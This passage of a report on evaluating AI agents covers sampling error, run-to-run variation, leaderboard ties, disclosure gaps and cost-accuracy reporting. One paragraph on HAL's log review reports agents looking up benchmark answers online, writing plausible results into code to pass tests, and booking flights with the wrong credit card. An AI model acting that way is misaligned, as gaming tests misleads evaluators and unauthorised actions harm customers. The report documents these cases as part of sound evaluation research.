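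They blame most of these discrepancies on a lack of standards rather than on the developers. HumanEval was designed for single model calls, so every agent developer had to adapt it. Cost also discouraged repeated runs. At SWE-agent's limit of $4 per task, one run of the full SWE-bench could cost over $8,000.

### Two sources of error

Even a flawless evaluation has sampling error. If an agent solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error of its score is

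√(p(1 − p)/n),

and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. At 70% on 500 tasks, that is about 4 points either way. On 100 tasks, it is about 9 points.

This error has two sources, as Wang (2025) explains in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. One is the choice of tasks, because another 500 tasks might have been easier or harder. The other is run-to-run variation, because the agent may solve a task today and fail it tomorrow. If pᵢ is the probability that the agent solves task i and p is the average over all tasks, then

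p(1 − p) = variance of pᵢ + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The first term on the right comes from the choice of tasks and the second from run-to-run variation.

Suppose an agent solves the same 70% of the tasks on every run. Its score never changes between runs, but the interval for its score on new tasks of the same kind is still 4 points either way. If it instead has a 70% chance of solving each task, all of the error comes from run-to-run variation, and averaging over more runs would remove nearly all of it.

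Real agents are somewhere in between. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), the model Devstral 2 averaged 63.5% over ten runs of SWE-bench Verified in a minimal scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The formula gives a total standard error of 2.2 points for one run, so run-to-run variation accounts for about a quarter of the variance. Even unlimited reruns would leave a standard error of about 1.9 points from the choice of tasks.

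Benchmark tasks are also not chosen at random in practice, and some of SWE-bench's 12 projects supply many more tasks than others. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) recalculated the scores of the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified so that every project counted equally. Of the 45 gaps between pairs of agents, 31 changed by at least 2 points and seven by at least 5. Neither weighting is wrong, but a lead that depends on the weighting is weak evidence that one agent is better at repairing software in general.

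### Why paired comparisons are tighter

When two agents attempt the same tasks, we can compare them using only the tasks on which their results differ. Suppose that, out of 500 tasks, both agents solve 320, both fail 120, agent A alone solves 35, and agent B alone solves 25, for scores of 71% and 69%. If the agents were equally good, each of the 60 tasks on which they differ would be like a coin toss, and A's lead would have a standard deviation of √60, or 7.7 tasks. A's lead of ten tasks is therefore well within chance. A lead would have to be about 15 tasks, or 3 percentage points, to be statistically significant.

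If the two agents had attempted different sets of 500 tasks, a lead would have to be about 5.7 points to be significant. A smaller lead can be significant in the paired comparison because a hard set of tasks lowers both scores.

Pairing therefore removes much of the error from the choice of tasks. Wang found that on many benchmarks, most of the remaining error is run-to-run variation, so averaging over repeated runs is especially useful in paired comparisons. For two models that each solve about half of HumanEval, the smallest significant difference is about 11 points without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with pairing and an average over many runs.

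*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a paired test on two single runs describes those runs and can't establish that the methods differ. By Wang's reasoning this is too strict, because each task's result already includes ordinary randomness, and 500 tasks give 500 separate draws. But the test would miss anything that affects a whole run at once, such as a slow server or a change in the model behind a commercial service, and detecting that takes more runs.

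### How much agents vary from run to run

Bjarnason and colleagues ran each combination of three open models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 attempts in total. The variation of 2.2 to 6.0 points mentioned earlier comes from these runs. Across the 12 setups, the standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

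Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation, and Qwen3-32B still scored between 19.8% and 25.2% in one scaffold. Small differences in rounding and in how a server groups its requests can still change a token, and an agent's later actions depend on its earlier ones. In two runs on a Django task, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the agent searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole directory and fixed the problem.

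Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs a comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ points at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation from run to run. With σ at 1.5 points, that is nine runs each for a difference of 2 points and 36 for a difference of 1 point. Two runs each are enough for 5 points. These numbers apply to a difference on the same 500 tasks, and the agents could still compare differently on new ones.

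Results on individual tasks can vary much more. On an expense reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. With one run per model, either could have looked far better than the other.

### The effect of computing infrastructure

An agent that runs programs can fail because its computer is too slow or has too little memory. In Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by 6 points between the best-resourced and worst-resourced setups. Averaging over more runs on the same machines won't remove this effect, because it is systematic.

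*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that removing the limits on memory and time raised scores on the same benchmark by about 5 to 10 points. Most of the gain came from a few tasks, such as training a text classifier, that agents solved reliably when they had enough time. Slow responses from the model's provider also counted against the time limit. Running several tasks at once slowed software downloads, because the tasks shared a network connection. The same agent could therefore score lower on a busy afternoon than at night.

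Some trials never produce a usable result. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) excluded about 27% of Terminal-Bench trials from its analysis because of problems such as crashed environments and failed logins. Excluding these trials is reasonable if the agent didn't cause the problems. But a developer who excludes crashed trials will report a higher score than one who counts them as failures, and readers can't tell which method was used unless both developers report how many trials they excluded.

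Terminal-Bench's maintainers responded in version 4.0 by giving every task an eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely or never reach. They also changed the meaning of the version number. When the first part changes, old scores are no longer comparable and agents have to run again. When the second part changes, only the grading has to be redone, and when the third changes, old results remain valid. This is a simple way to prevent people from comparing scores from versions that are effectively different tests.

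### Neighbours on the SWE-bench leaderboard

With errors of this size, a leaderboard can't rank closely matched agents. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied a paired test to the top 30 entries on SWE-bench Verified's official leaderboard, all submitted by the end of 2025. None of the 29 neighbouring pairs differed significantly. The two entries in a typical pair had different results on 61 tasks, but their totals differed by only one. The test can find differences, since it separated 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs on the full SWE-bench, which has more tasks and a much wider range of scores.

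The top ten agents all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51. Deleting those tasks would spread out the scores and make the ranking look more precise, but it wouldn't help a paired test, which already gives them no weight. Liu and colleagues estimate that a significant difference between a typical pair of the leading agents would require about 26,000 tasks of the same kind.

They also found five cases in which developers had submitted the same model and scaffold more than once. The scores differed by a median of 5.4 points. The largest difference was for the scaffold EPAM AI/Run, which scored 39.6%, 55.4% and 62.8% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its developers had probably improved it between submissions, so the difference probably reflects more than run-to-run variation, and the names of a model and a scaffold aren't enough to identify what someone tested.

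Dong, Zhan and Hu also accounted for errors in the benchmark's tests. They used stricter tests from another project, SWE-ABS, to check patches that had passed. For the median agent in the top 30, the stricter tests rejected 17.7% of those patches. Test errors can change the ranking if they affect some agents more than others, and the rejection rate ranged from 10.8% to 23.2%. It differed between agents by about 2 points more than chance would explain, while the scores of neighbouring agents in the ranking were typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart.

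Correcting the scores reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that weren't tied. Dong, Zhan and Hu found that deleting the same share of passes at random also reversed about eight, so the reversals alone don't show that the corrected ranking is better. The order of neighbours was mostly noise before and after the correction. The stricter tests were more useful for finding a leading group, since they reduced the number of agents statistically tied with the leader from 23 of the 30 to five.

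### What benchmark papers disclose

Rerunning a result requires knowing how the original researchers got it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began with two reported SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for what was supposedly the same model. After an afternoon of reading, they still couldn't tell which score to cite.

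They then scored 12 well-known benchmark papers on five kinds of information: the exact version of the benchmark, the scaffold and its environment, the model settings, the cost, and a breakdown of failures. Each item scored 1 if disclosed, 0.5 if partly disclosed and 0 if absent. The eight agent papers averaged 0.38, ranging from 0.20 for SWE-bench and GAIA to 0.70 for AgentBench. The four papers on older, static benchmarks, such as HumanEval, averaged 0.66. None of the agent papers reported what it cost to run the models, and none identified the software environment precisely enough for others to recreate it.

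The two averages aren't quite comparable, since the scaffold category applied only to agents. By Moghadasi and Ghaderi's own scores, that category raised the agent average from 0.36 to 0.38, although they suggest that it had the opposite effect. The cost category may have favoured the static papers. The paper on MBPP, a set of programming exercises, got full marks for reporting the computation used in training, while SWE-bench got zero even though it reported the same kind of information. If MBPP had also got zero, the static average would be 0.59, still well above the agent average.

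The audit is a pilot. A single auditor made one pass through the papers, and for OSWorld and MLE-bench worked only from the abstract and the instructions on GitHub. A second auditor might well change several scores. The finding about cost is probably the most reliable, because it required less judgement than the others. A low score means that other researchers would have trouble repeating the experiments, not that the experiments were bad.

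### The September 2026 launch tables

Companies' launch announcements have similar gaps. In early September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI released models within a week of each other, and all four announcements included results on the software benchmark DeepSWE.

| Model | Developer | DeepSWE score at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 67.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 73.7% |
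| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 74.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 75.4% |

In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) warns against reading these results as a ranking, because the companies tested different combinations of model and scaffold under conditions that they only partly disclosed. Sampling error is another reason for caution. On the 106 DeepSWE tasks whose graders *Veritas* checked, a score near 74% would have an interval of about 8 points either way, as wide as the whole range in the table.

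The companies copied many of their competitors' scores in these announcements from other sources. Google took rival models' DeepSWE scores from a public leaderboard and one OSWorld 2.0 result from Anthropic's announcement. Meta used leaderboards, other companies' figures and its own tests. OpenAI's table repeats a row of four Terminal-Bench scores exactly as Anthropic had published them.

Marie doesn't object to copying a score if the source is clear and the conditions match. But a company may tune the scaffold and settings for its new model, then compare it with a rival's older score from a less favourable setup. The rival's score is then a weak baseline, and readers can't tell this from the table.

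The companies' figures for the same older models show how much the conditions can matter.

| Benchmark | Model | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench | Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

Differences of 23 and 27 points on AutomationBench are too large to be ordinary noise. They could come from another version of the benchmark, a different scaffold or a larger budget. A company that took its own new model's score from one setup and Opus 5's from the other could report a gain of more than 20 points without having improved anything. Comparisons within each table are only slightly safer. Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol in both, by 7.3 points in Anthropic's table and 3.6 in Meta's.

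## Reporting cost alongside accuracy

The same model can get two different scores because one run had a larger budget. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues therefore called on researchers to report an agent's cost alongside its accuracy. Cost can be measured in dollars, tokens or time, and a system that uses little of one can use a lot of another.

### The Pareto frontier

The Pareto frontier is the set of systems that no other system beats on both accuracy and cost. Here are four invented systems.

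| System | Cost per task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | $0.10 | 40% |
| B | $0.30 | 45% |
| C | $0.50 | 70% |
| D | $0.80 | 65% |

A, B and C are on the frontier because each is the most accurate system among those that cost the same or less. D is off the frontier because C is cheaper and more accurate.

Kapoor and colleagues use a stricter version that also excludes B. If a user tossed a coin for each task to choose between A and C, the average cost would be $0.30, the same as B's, but the average accuracy would be 55%, 10 points higher. Other odds give the other points on the straight line between A and C, so B is not worth choosing unless it reaches that line. Kapoor and colleagues call a frontier drawn with such lines convex. In the HumanEval reruns, their rule excludes even a single GPT-4 call, which cost $1.93 and scored 89.6%. Using the warming baseline for three-quarters of the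 problems and escalation for the rest would cost about the same and score about 91%.

The argument works for averages over many tasks, but it doesn't help a buyer who can't tolerate A's failure rate on any task. A user who can tell which tasks are hard should do better by sending those tasks to C than by flipping a coin.

Noise in the scores makes the frontier uncertain too. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) drew frontiers for seven benchmarks from the records of HAL, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They found no statistically significant gain in accuracy for 27 of the 35 steps from one run to the next more expensive one. On a small subset of SWE-bench Verified, the leading run cost $170.78 and another cost $34.16. The less expensive run solved seven fewer of the 48 tasks, a gap of 14.6 percentage points that wasn't statistically significant.

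This doesn't show the two were equally good, because 48 tasks are too few to tell. Even if the same agent wins every task on which two agents differ, it must win at least six for the difference to be significant (2 × 0.5⁶ = 3.1%), or 12.5 points on this benchmark. On USACO, a set of 307 programming-contest problems, all four steps were significant.

### HAL's results and current status

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest part of HAL's work. The team tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. Most benchmarks had at least one scaffold designed for them, and three were also run with the general-purpose Generalist scaffold. The team ran 21,730 attempts at individual tasks for about $40,000. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rankings are now mostly of historical interest.

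Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive model, was on the cost-accuracy frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks. It cost $15 per million input tokens, compared with $1.25 for GPT-5, so it needed a large lead in accuracy to justify its price. Gemini 2.0 Flash, at $0.10, was on the frontier for seven benchmarks. A model that cheap can reach the frontier by solving only a few tasks, so this result doesn't show that it is a good agent.

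Cost also depended heavily on the scaffold. On Online-Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 37% for $246 with SeeAct and 40% for $1,577 with Browser Use. The Generalist was cheaper than the specialised scaffold in 20 of 24 comparisons using the same model, though it was usually less accurate.

The most quoted finding concerns reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers. Higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. According to the paper's abstract, higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, but the 21 include any ties. If effort made no difference, about half of the comparisons would come out lower by chance, and ties would add a few more. This is weak evidence that extra reasoning hurts accuracy, though it does suggest that any benefit was too small to detect reliably in single runs. "High" effort also meant only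 4,096 reasoning tokens for Anthropic's models, and OpenAI doesn't publish its equivalent.

HAL's team also had a language model read the agents' logs on four benchmarks, and checked a sample of its findings by hand. In eight cases on AssistantBench, agents found the benchmark's answers online. Agents on two science benchmarks wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. Some airline agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. A benchmark gives zero both to an agent that does this and to one that declines to act, although a customer would much prefer the agent that declines. The team also found that an official τ-bench agent had some of the benchmark's tasks among its worked examples, and discarded that agent's results, which had cost about $1,000 to produce.

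Most of HAL's results come from one run because the average run cost $13 on the cheapest benchmark and $452 on Online-Mind2Web. Someone who only needs to choose an agent can spend much less. Srinivasan and Menzies used HAL's records to simulate successive halving, which gives every candidate the same small budget, drops the worse half and repeats. On the SWE-bench subset, successive halving met their target for choosing a good affordable agent at 6.6% of the cost of testing everything. None of the more complex methods met the target for less on any of the seven benchmarks. The simulation assumed that the evaluator knew each task's cost in advance, and the advantage narrowed without that knowledge.

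Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* now lists 26,597 attempts, but the team has stopped adding new models and is working on measures of reliability instead. The team has declared one benchmark, CORE-Bench, solved. Claude Opus 4.5, running in Claude Code, scored 77.8% on it, or 95.5% after manual grading, for $87. The older Opus 4.1 scored 51.1% for $412 in a scaffold built for the benchmark.

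The leaderboard also includes a strong simple baseline on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark. o3 with tools scored 9.2% for $111.11, while o4-mini, a much cheaper model, got the same score for $1.74 in a zero-shot scaffold. The 64-fold difference in cost is probably too large, because Liu found that HAL double-counted model calls in most SciCode runs with tools but in none of the zero-shot runs. Halving the higher figure still leaves a 32-fold difference, although some of it comes from the choice of model.

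### What counts as cost

Dhakal and colleagues' tests of the Codex agent on security challenges show how the choice of measure can reverse a verdict.

| Model | Solved | Dollars per pass | Tokens per pass | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | $27.71 | 92 million | 165 seconds |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | $50.49 | 145 million | 106 seconds |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | $69.53 | 51 million | 54 seconds |

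GPT-5.5 beats both older models outright when usage is measured in tokens or time, but it is the most expensive of the three in dollars because each token costs more. Similarly, in HAL, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier for three of eight benchmarks but on the dollar frontier for only one.

Token counts are useful for comparing scaffolds that run the same model, but a simple total weights input, output and cached tokens equally, even though their prices can differ fiftyfold. Counting only thinking tokens leaves out everything the model reads, and counting calls is cruder still. Counts from different scaffolds may not be comparable either. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office work, plots accuracy against steps and tokens but warns that each scaffold counts them in its own units.

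Elapsed time matters when someone is waiting. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) plots both dollars and time for systems that summarise medical evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was on the time frontier but not the dollar frontier, and the opposite was true of the research agent DR Tulu. Time is also hard to measure fairly. HAL's team doesn't consider its own timings representative because it ran so many tasks in parallel.

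Some researchers combine cost and accuracy in one number. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) describes the cost-of-pass, which is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. It is $0.25 for invented system A and $0.71 for invented system C. The cost-of-pass is the expected cost of getting one correct answer if the user can recognise it and attempts are independent. Like any average, it hides the tasks that a system can never solve.

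An average cost can also hide how expensive failures are. In Dhakal and colleagues' tests with GPT-5.5, a solved challenge cost $0.44 and a failed one cost $3.47, because the agent kept working until it gave up or used up its budget.

A company that needs dependable results may also want to know a model's cost per task solved on every attempt. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested 18 models on business workflows, with 20 attempts at every task. GPT-5.6 Sol was the cheapest per successful attempt, at about 13 cents, and GPT-6 Astra was eighth. When the models were ranked by total cost divided by the number of tasks solved in all 20 attempts, GPT-6 Astra moved up to second, at $7.45 per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell to third.

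### Asking about a novel once or many times

A benchmark can also measure the right kind of cost under an unrealistic pattern of use. Kapoor and colleagues showed this in 2024 with NovelQA, a set of about 2,300 questions on 88 novels. They compared giving GPT-4 the whole novel with retrieving ten short passages for each question. The two methods were almost equally accurate, at 67.8% and 67.9%.

NovelQA sends a novel to the model once, followed by all the questions about it. With this setup, providing the full text cost $99.80 and using retrieval cost $52.80. Readers normally ask questions one at a time, and the model must process the novel again each time. For a single question about a new novel, the full text cost about $1.12 and retrieval about 5 cents, including the cost of preparing the novel for search. The benchmark therefore made retrieval look about half the price of the full text,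 when it was almost 22 times cheaper in realistic use.

Retrieval has an even larger cost advantage on further questions, because the program has already prepared the novel. Each costs about 2 cents, a fiftieth of the price of sending the full text again.

NovelQA was designed to test how well models handle long texts, so it sensibly avoids paying for the same novel 26 times. But it would be a mistake to choose a product's design based on the cost of running the benchmark.

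### Paying once for a cheaper agent

Designing an agent costs money too. Kapoor and colleagues separate this fixed cost from the variable cost of each use. They illustrate the difference with HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They started with agents built in DSPy, a toolkit that improves prompts automatically, partly by adding up to eight worked examples. The examples raise accuracy, but the model has to read them again for every question.

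Kapoor and colleagues instead used a program to search for prompts that were both accurate and short. It varied the number and choice of examples, the formatting instructions and the temperature. They measured accuracy as the share of questions for which the agent found all the necessary articles.

| Model and design | Accuracy | Fixed cost | Cost per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, standard examples | 47.0% | $0.03 | $0.38 |
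| GPT-3.5, search for short prompts | 50.9% | $2.71 | $0.17 |
| Llama-3-70B, standard examples | 62.2% | $0.03 | $0.66 |
| Llama-3-70B, search for short prompts | 60.1% | $3.84 | $0.37 |

They report that the search lowered the variable cost by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama-3, at similar accuracy. With GPT-3.5, the search adds $2.69 to the fixed cost and saves about a fifth of a cent per question, so it pays for itself after roughly 1,300 questions. The standard examples are therefore cheaper for a developer who expects 200 questions, but not for one who expects a million.

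The choice of baseline matters here too. The search for short prompts pays for itself almost immediately when compared with DSPy's more expensive optimiser, which had already cost $2.70 for the GPT-3.5 agent.

### Changing prices and cached text

Even a carefully defined dollar cost can be wrong or quickly out of date. OpenAI, for example, cut the price of o3 by 80% after its release. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* therefore recommends recording the date and source of the prices with every dollar figure.

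Caching, the discount for text that an agent sends again, causes larger errors. Srinivasan and Menzies calculate the cost of a model call as

C = (I − R − W)p_I + R·p_R + W·p_W + O·p_O,

where I is all the input, R is the part read from the cache, W is the part written to it and O is the output. Each p is the price per token of that kind.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) lists prices for Claude Opus 4.7. A million tokens cost $5 for ordinary input, $0.50 for cache reads, $6.25 for short-term cache writes and $25 for output. A task with 350,000 tokens of cache reads, 40,000 of cache writes, 10,000 of ordinary input and 5,000 of output would cost $0.60. Charging the ordinary rate for all input would bring the total to $2.13, more than three times as much.

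HAL's cost figures for SWE-agent contain this mistake, as its paper acknowledges. Srinivasan and Menzies estimated the cost of one run at $41.76, but the published figure was $489.29, 11.7 times as much. They attribute the gap to cache accounting. But if cache reads cost a tenth of the normal price, ignoring the discount can inflate a bill at most tenfold, so something else, such as double counting, may have contributed. Their own figures are also inexact, because they use standardised prices and sometimes have to estimate how cached tokens were divided among tasks.

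The double counting affected only some of HAL's rows, so it changed the systems' relative costs and the shape of the frontier. Neither error would matter for a ranking if it multiplied every cost by the same factor.

Caching also makes NovelQA's cost ratio a poor guide to current prices. With a 90% discount on cached text, another question about the same novel, asked before the cache expired, would cost about 11 cents with the full text. That is five times the price of retrieval instead of fifty.

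### Objections to controlling for cost

Prices fall, so a published cost may be obsolete within months. Kapoor and colleagues therefore propose publishing the input and output token counts as well, so that anyone can recalculate the cost, and they built a simple web page for doing so. If two scaffolds use the same model, a price cut leaves the ratio of their costs unchanged. Cost comparisons between models do change with prices, but buyers need to know about that change.

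Another objection comes from tests of frontier capabilities and safety. Someone who wants to know whether a model can break into a computer network needs the highest score the model can achieve, and a small budget could give false reassurance. This justifies testing with a large budget, but not leaving out the cost. An attack that costs $10 is a more widespread threat than one that costs $1 million, because more people can afford it. Simple baselines are also useful here, because if repeated sampling would find more successful attacks than the evaluator's elaborate agent does, a test that leaves out repeated sampling underestimates the danger.

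An expensive method may also become cheap, so it would be a mistake to judge every new idea by this year's prices. But cheaper tokens help the baseline too, so a method that loses to repeated sampling at every budget gains no advantage from a price cut. An expensive method has a better case if it wins at large budgets, as Google DeepMind's elaborate proof agent did on two of the hardest Erdős problems.

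Kapoor and colleagues address much of this by distinguishing between researchers and buyers. Researchers can control for computation instead of dollars, which keeps results stable and doesn't favour companies with cheap servers. Buyers need the actual price, and substitutes for it can mislead them. For example, Mistral advertised its Mixtral models by the number of parameters active at one time. By that measure, Mixtral 8x7B appeared to cost about the same as Llama 2 13B, but one provider charged twice as much for it in June 2024.

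Claims about scaffolds don't fit neatly into either category. They are scientific, so current prices matter little, but the scaffolds still need to be compared at a matched budget. When both scaffolds use the same model, reporting token counts by type is usually enough.

### Proposed reporting rules

| Proposal | What to report | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues, 2024 | Dollars with input and output tokens | HAL gives frontiers for both dollars and tokens |
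| Dhakal and colleagues | A plain agent with the same model; time, tokens, tool calls, spending cap, and costs of successes and failures | The specialised systems they compared give only some of these |
| Liu | Costs without nested duplicates; share of episodes graded; who took each logged action; grader version | HAL has added warnings but not recalculated its costs |
| Moghadasi and Ghaderi | Cost, settings and an identifying code for the exact scaffold | None of the eight agent papers they checked reported the cost of running the models |

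Reporting cost alongside accuracy has become more common, but it is not universal. *OfficePrism*, *One Success Isn't Reliability* and the study of medical evidence all include some kind of cost frontier, and Vals AI lists a cost per task. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), however, notes that the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard lacked the detailed per-run costs that HAL provides. The more specific rules are still mostly proposals.

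Of these, token counts split by type are probably the most useful, because they let readers correct other mistakes. Dhakal and colleagues' logging program used a provisional price for GPT-5.2, and they could calculate the correct cost afterwards from the token counts. But the spending limit had already stopped runs based on the provisional price, which they couldn't undo. A report therefore needs to state the spending limit as well as the final cost.

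A plain baseline with the same model is harder to provide because someone has to build and run it, and reviewers rarely have the time.

### Building baselines automatically

In an October 2026 experiment, Ellington and colleagues used 36 published deep-learning studies to test whether a language model could do this work. For each study's prediction task, Claude Opus 5 received the training data and wrote a baseline program to make predictions on test data whose answers it couldn't see. The program had 30 minutes, no graphics processor and no pretrained models. They repeated this five times per task and measured each baseline's strength on a scale where 0% is a trivial predictor's score and 100% is the published score.

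The median strength was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%. Strength fell below 50% on six tasks, all of which involved raw sequences, chemical structures or atomic coordinates. Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced no usable predictions, and counting those as zero lowers the mean to 79.6%.

More computation may help a little. On a separate set of nine tasks, mean strength rose from 88% with one short attempt to 96% with five hours of repeated improvement, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The longer runs also had access to task descriptions that often stated the published score.

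The model may have seen some of the papers or data in training. Removing the paper's text made little difference on the nine tasks, but removing the training data cut the median strength from 88% to 17%. This suggests that the baselines learned mainly from the data and didn't depend on remembered answers.

A published method may still be useful even if a strong baseline comes close to it. The last 5% of the distance may be the hardest and most valuable part, and the study may also contribute a scientific explanation. Ellington and colleagues compared their baselines with published scores and didn't rerun the original methods, so differences in the reconstructed data could favour either the baselines or the published methods. They also selected studies with public data, and these studies may not be typical.

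All 36 tasks have fixed inputs and a numerical score, so a baseline is easy to test. On an agent benchmark, the model would also have to connect a new scaffold to the tools and grader correctly. A mistake there could produce the kind of weak baseline that the method is meant to prevent.
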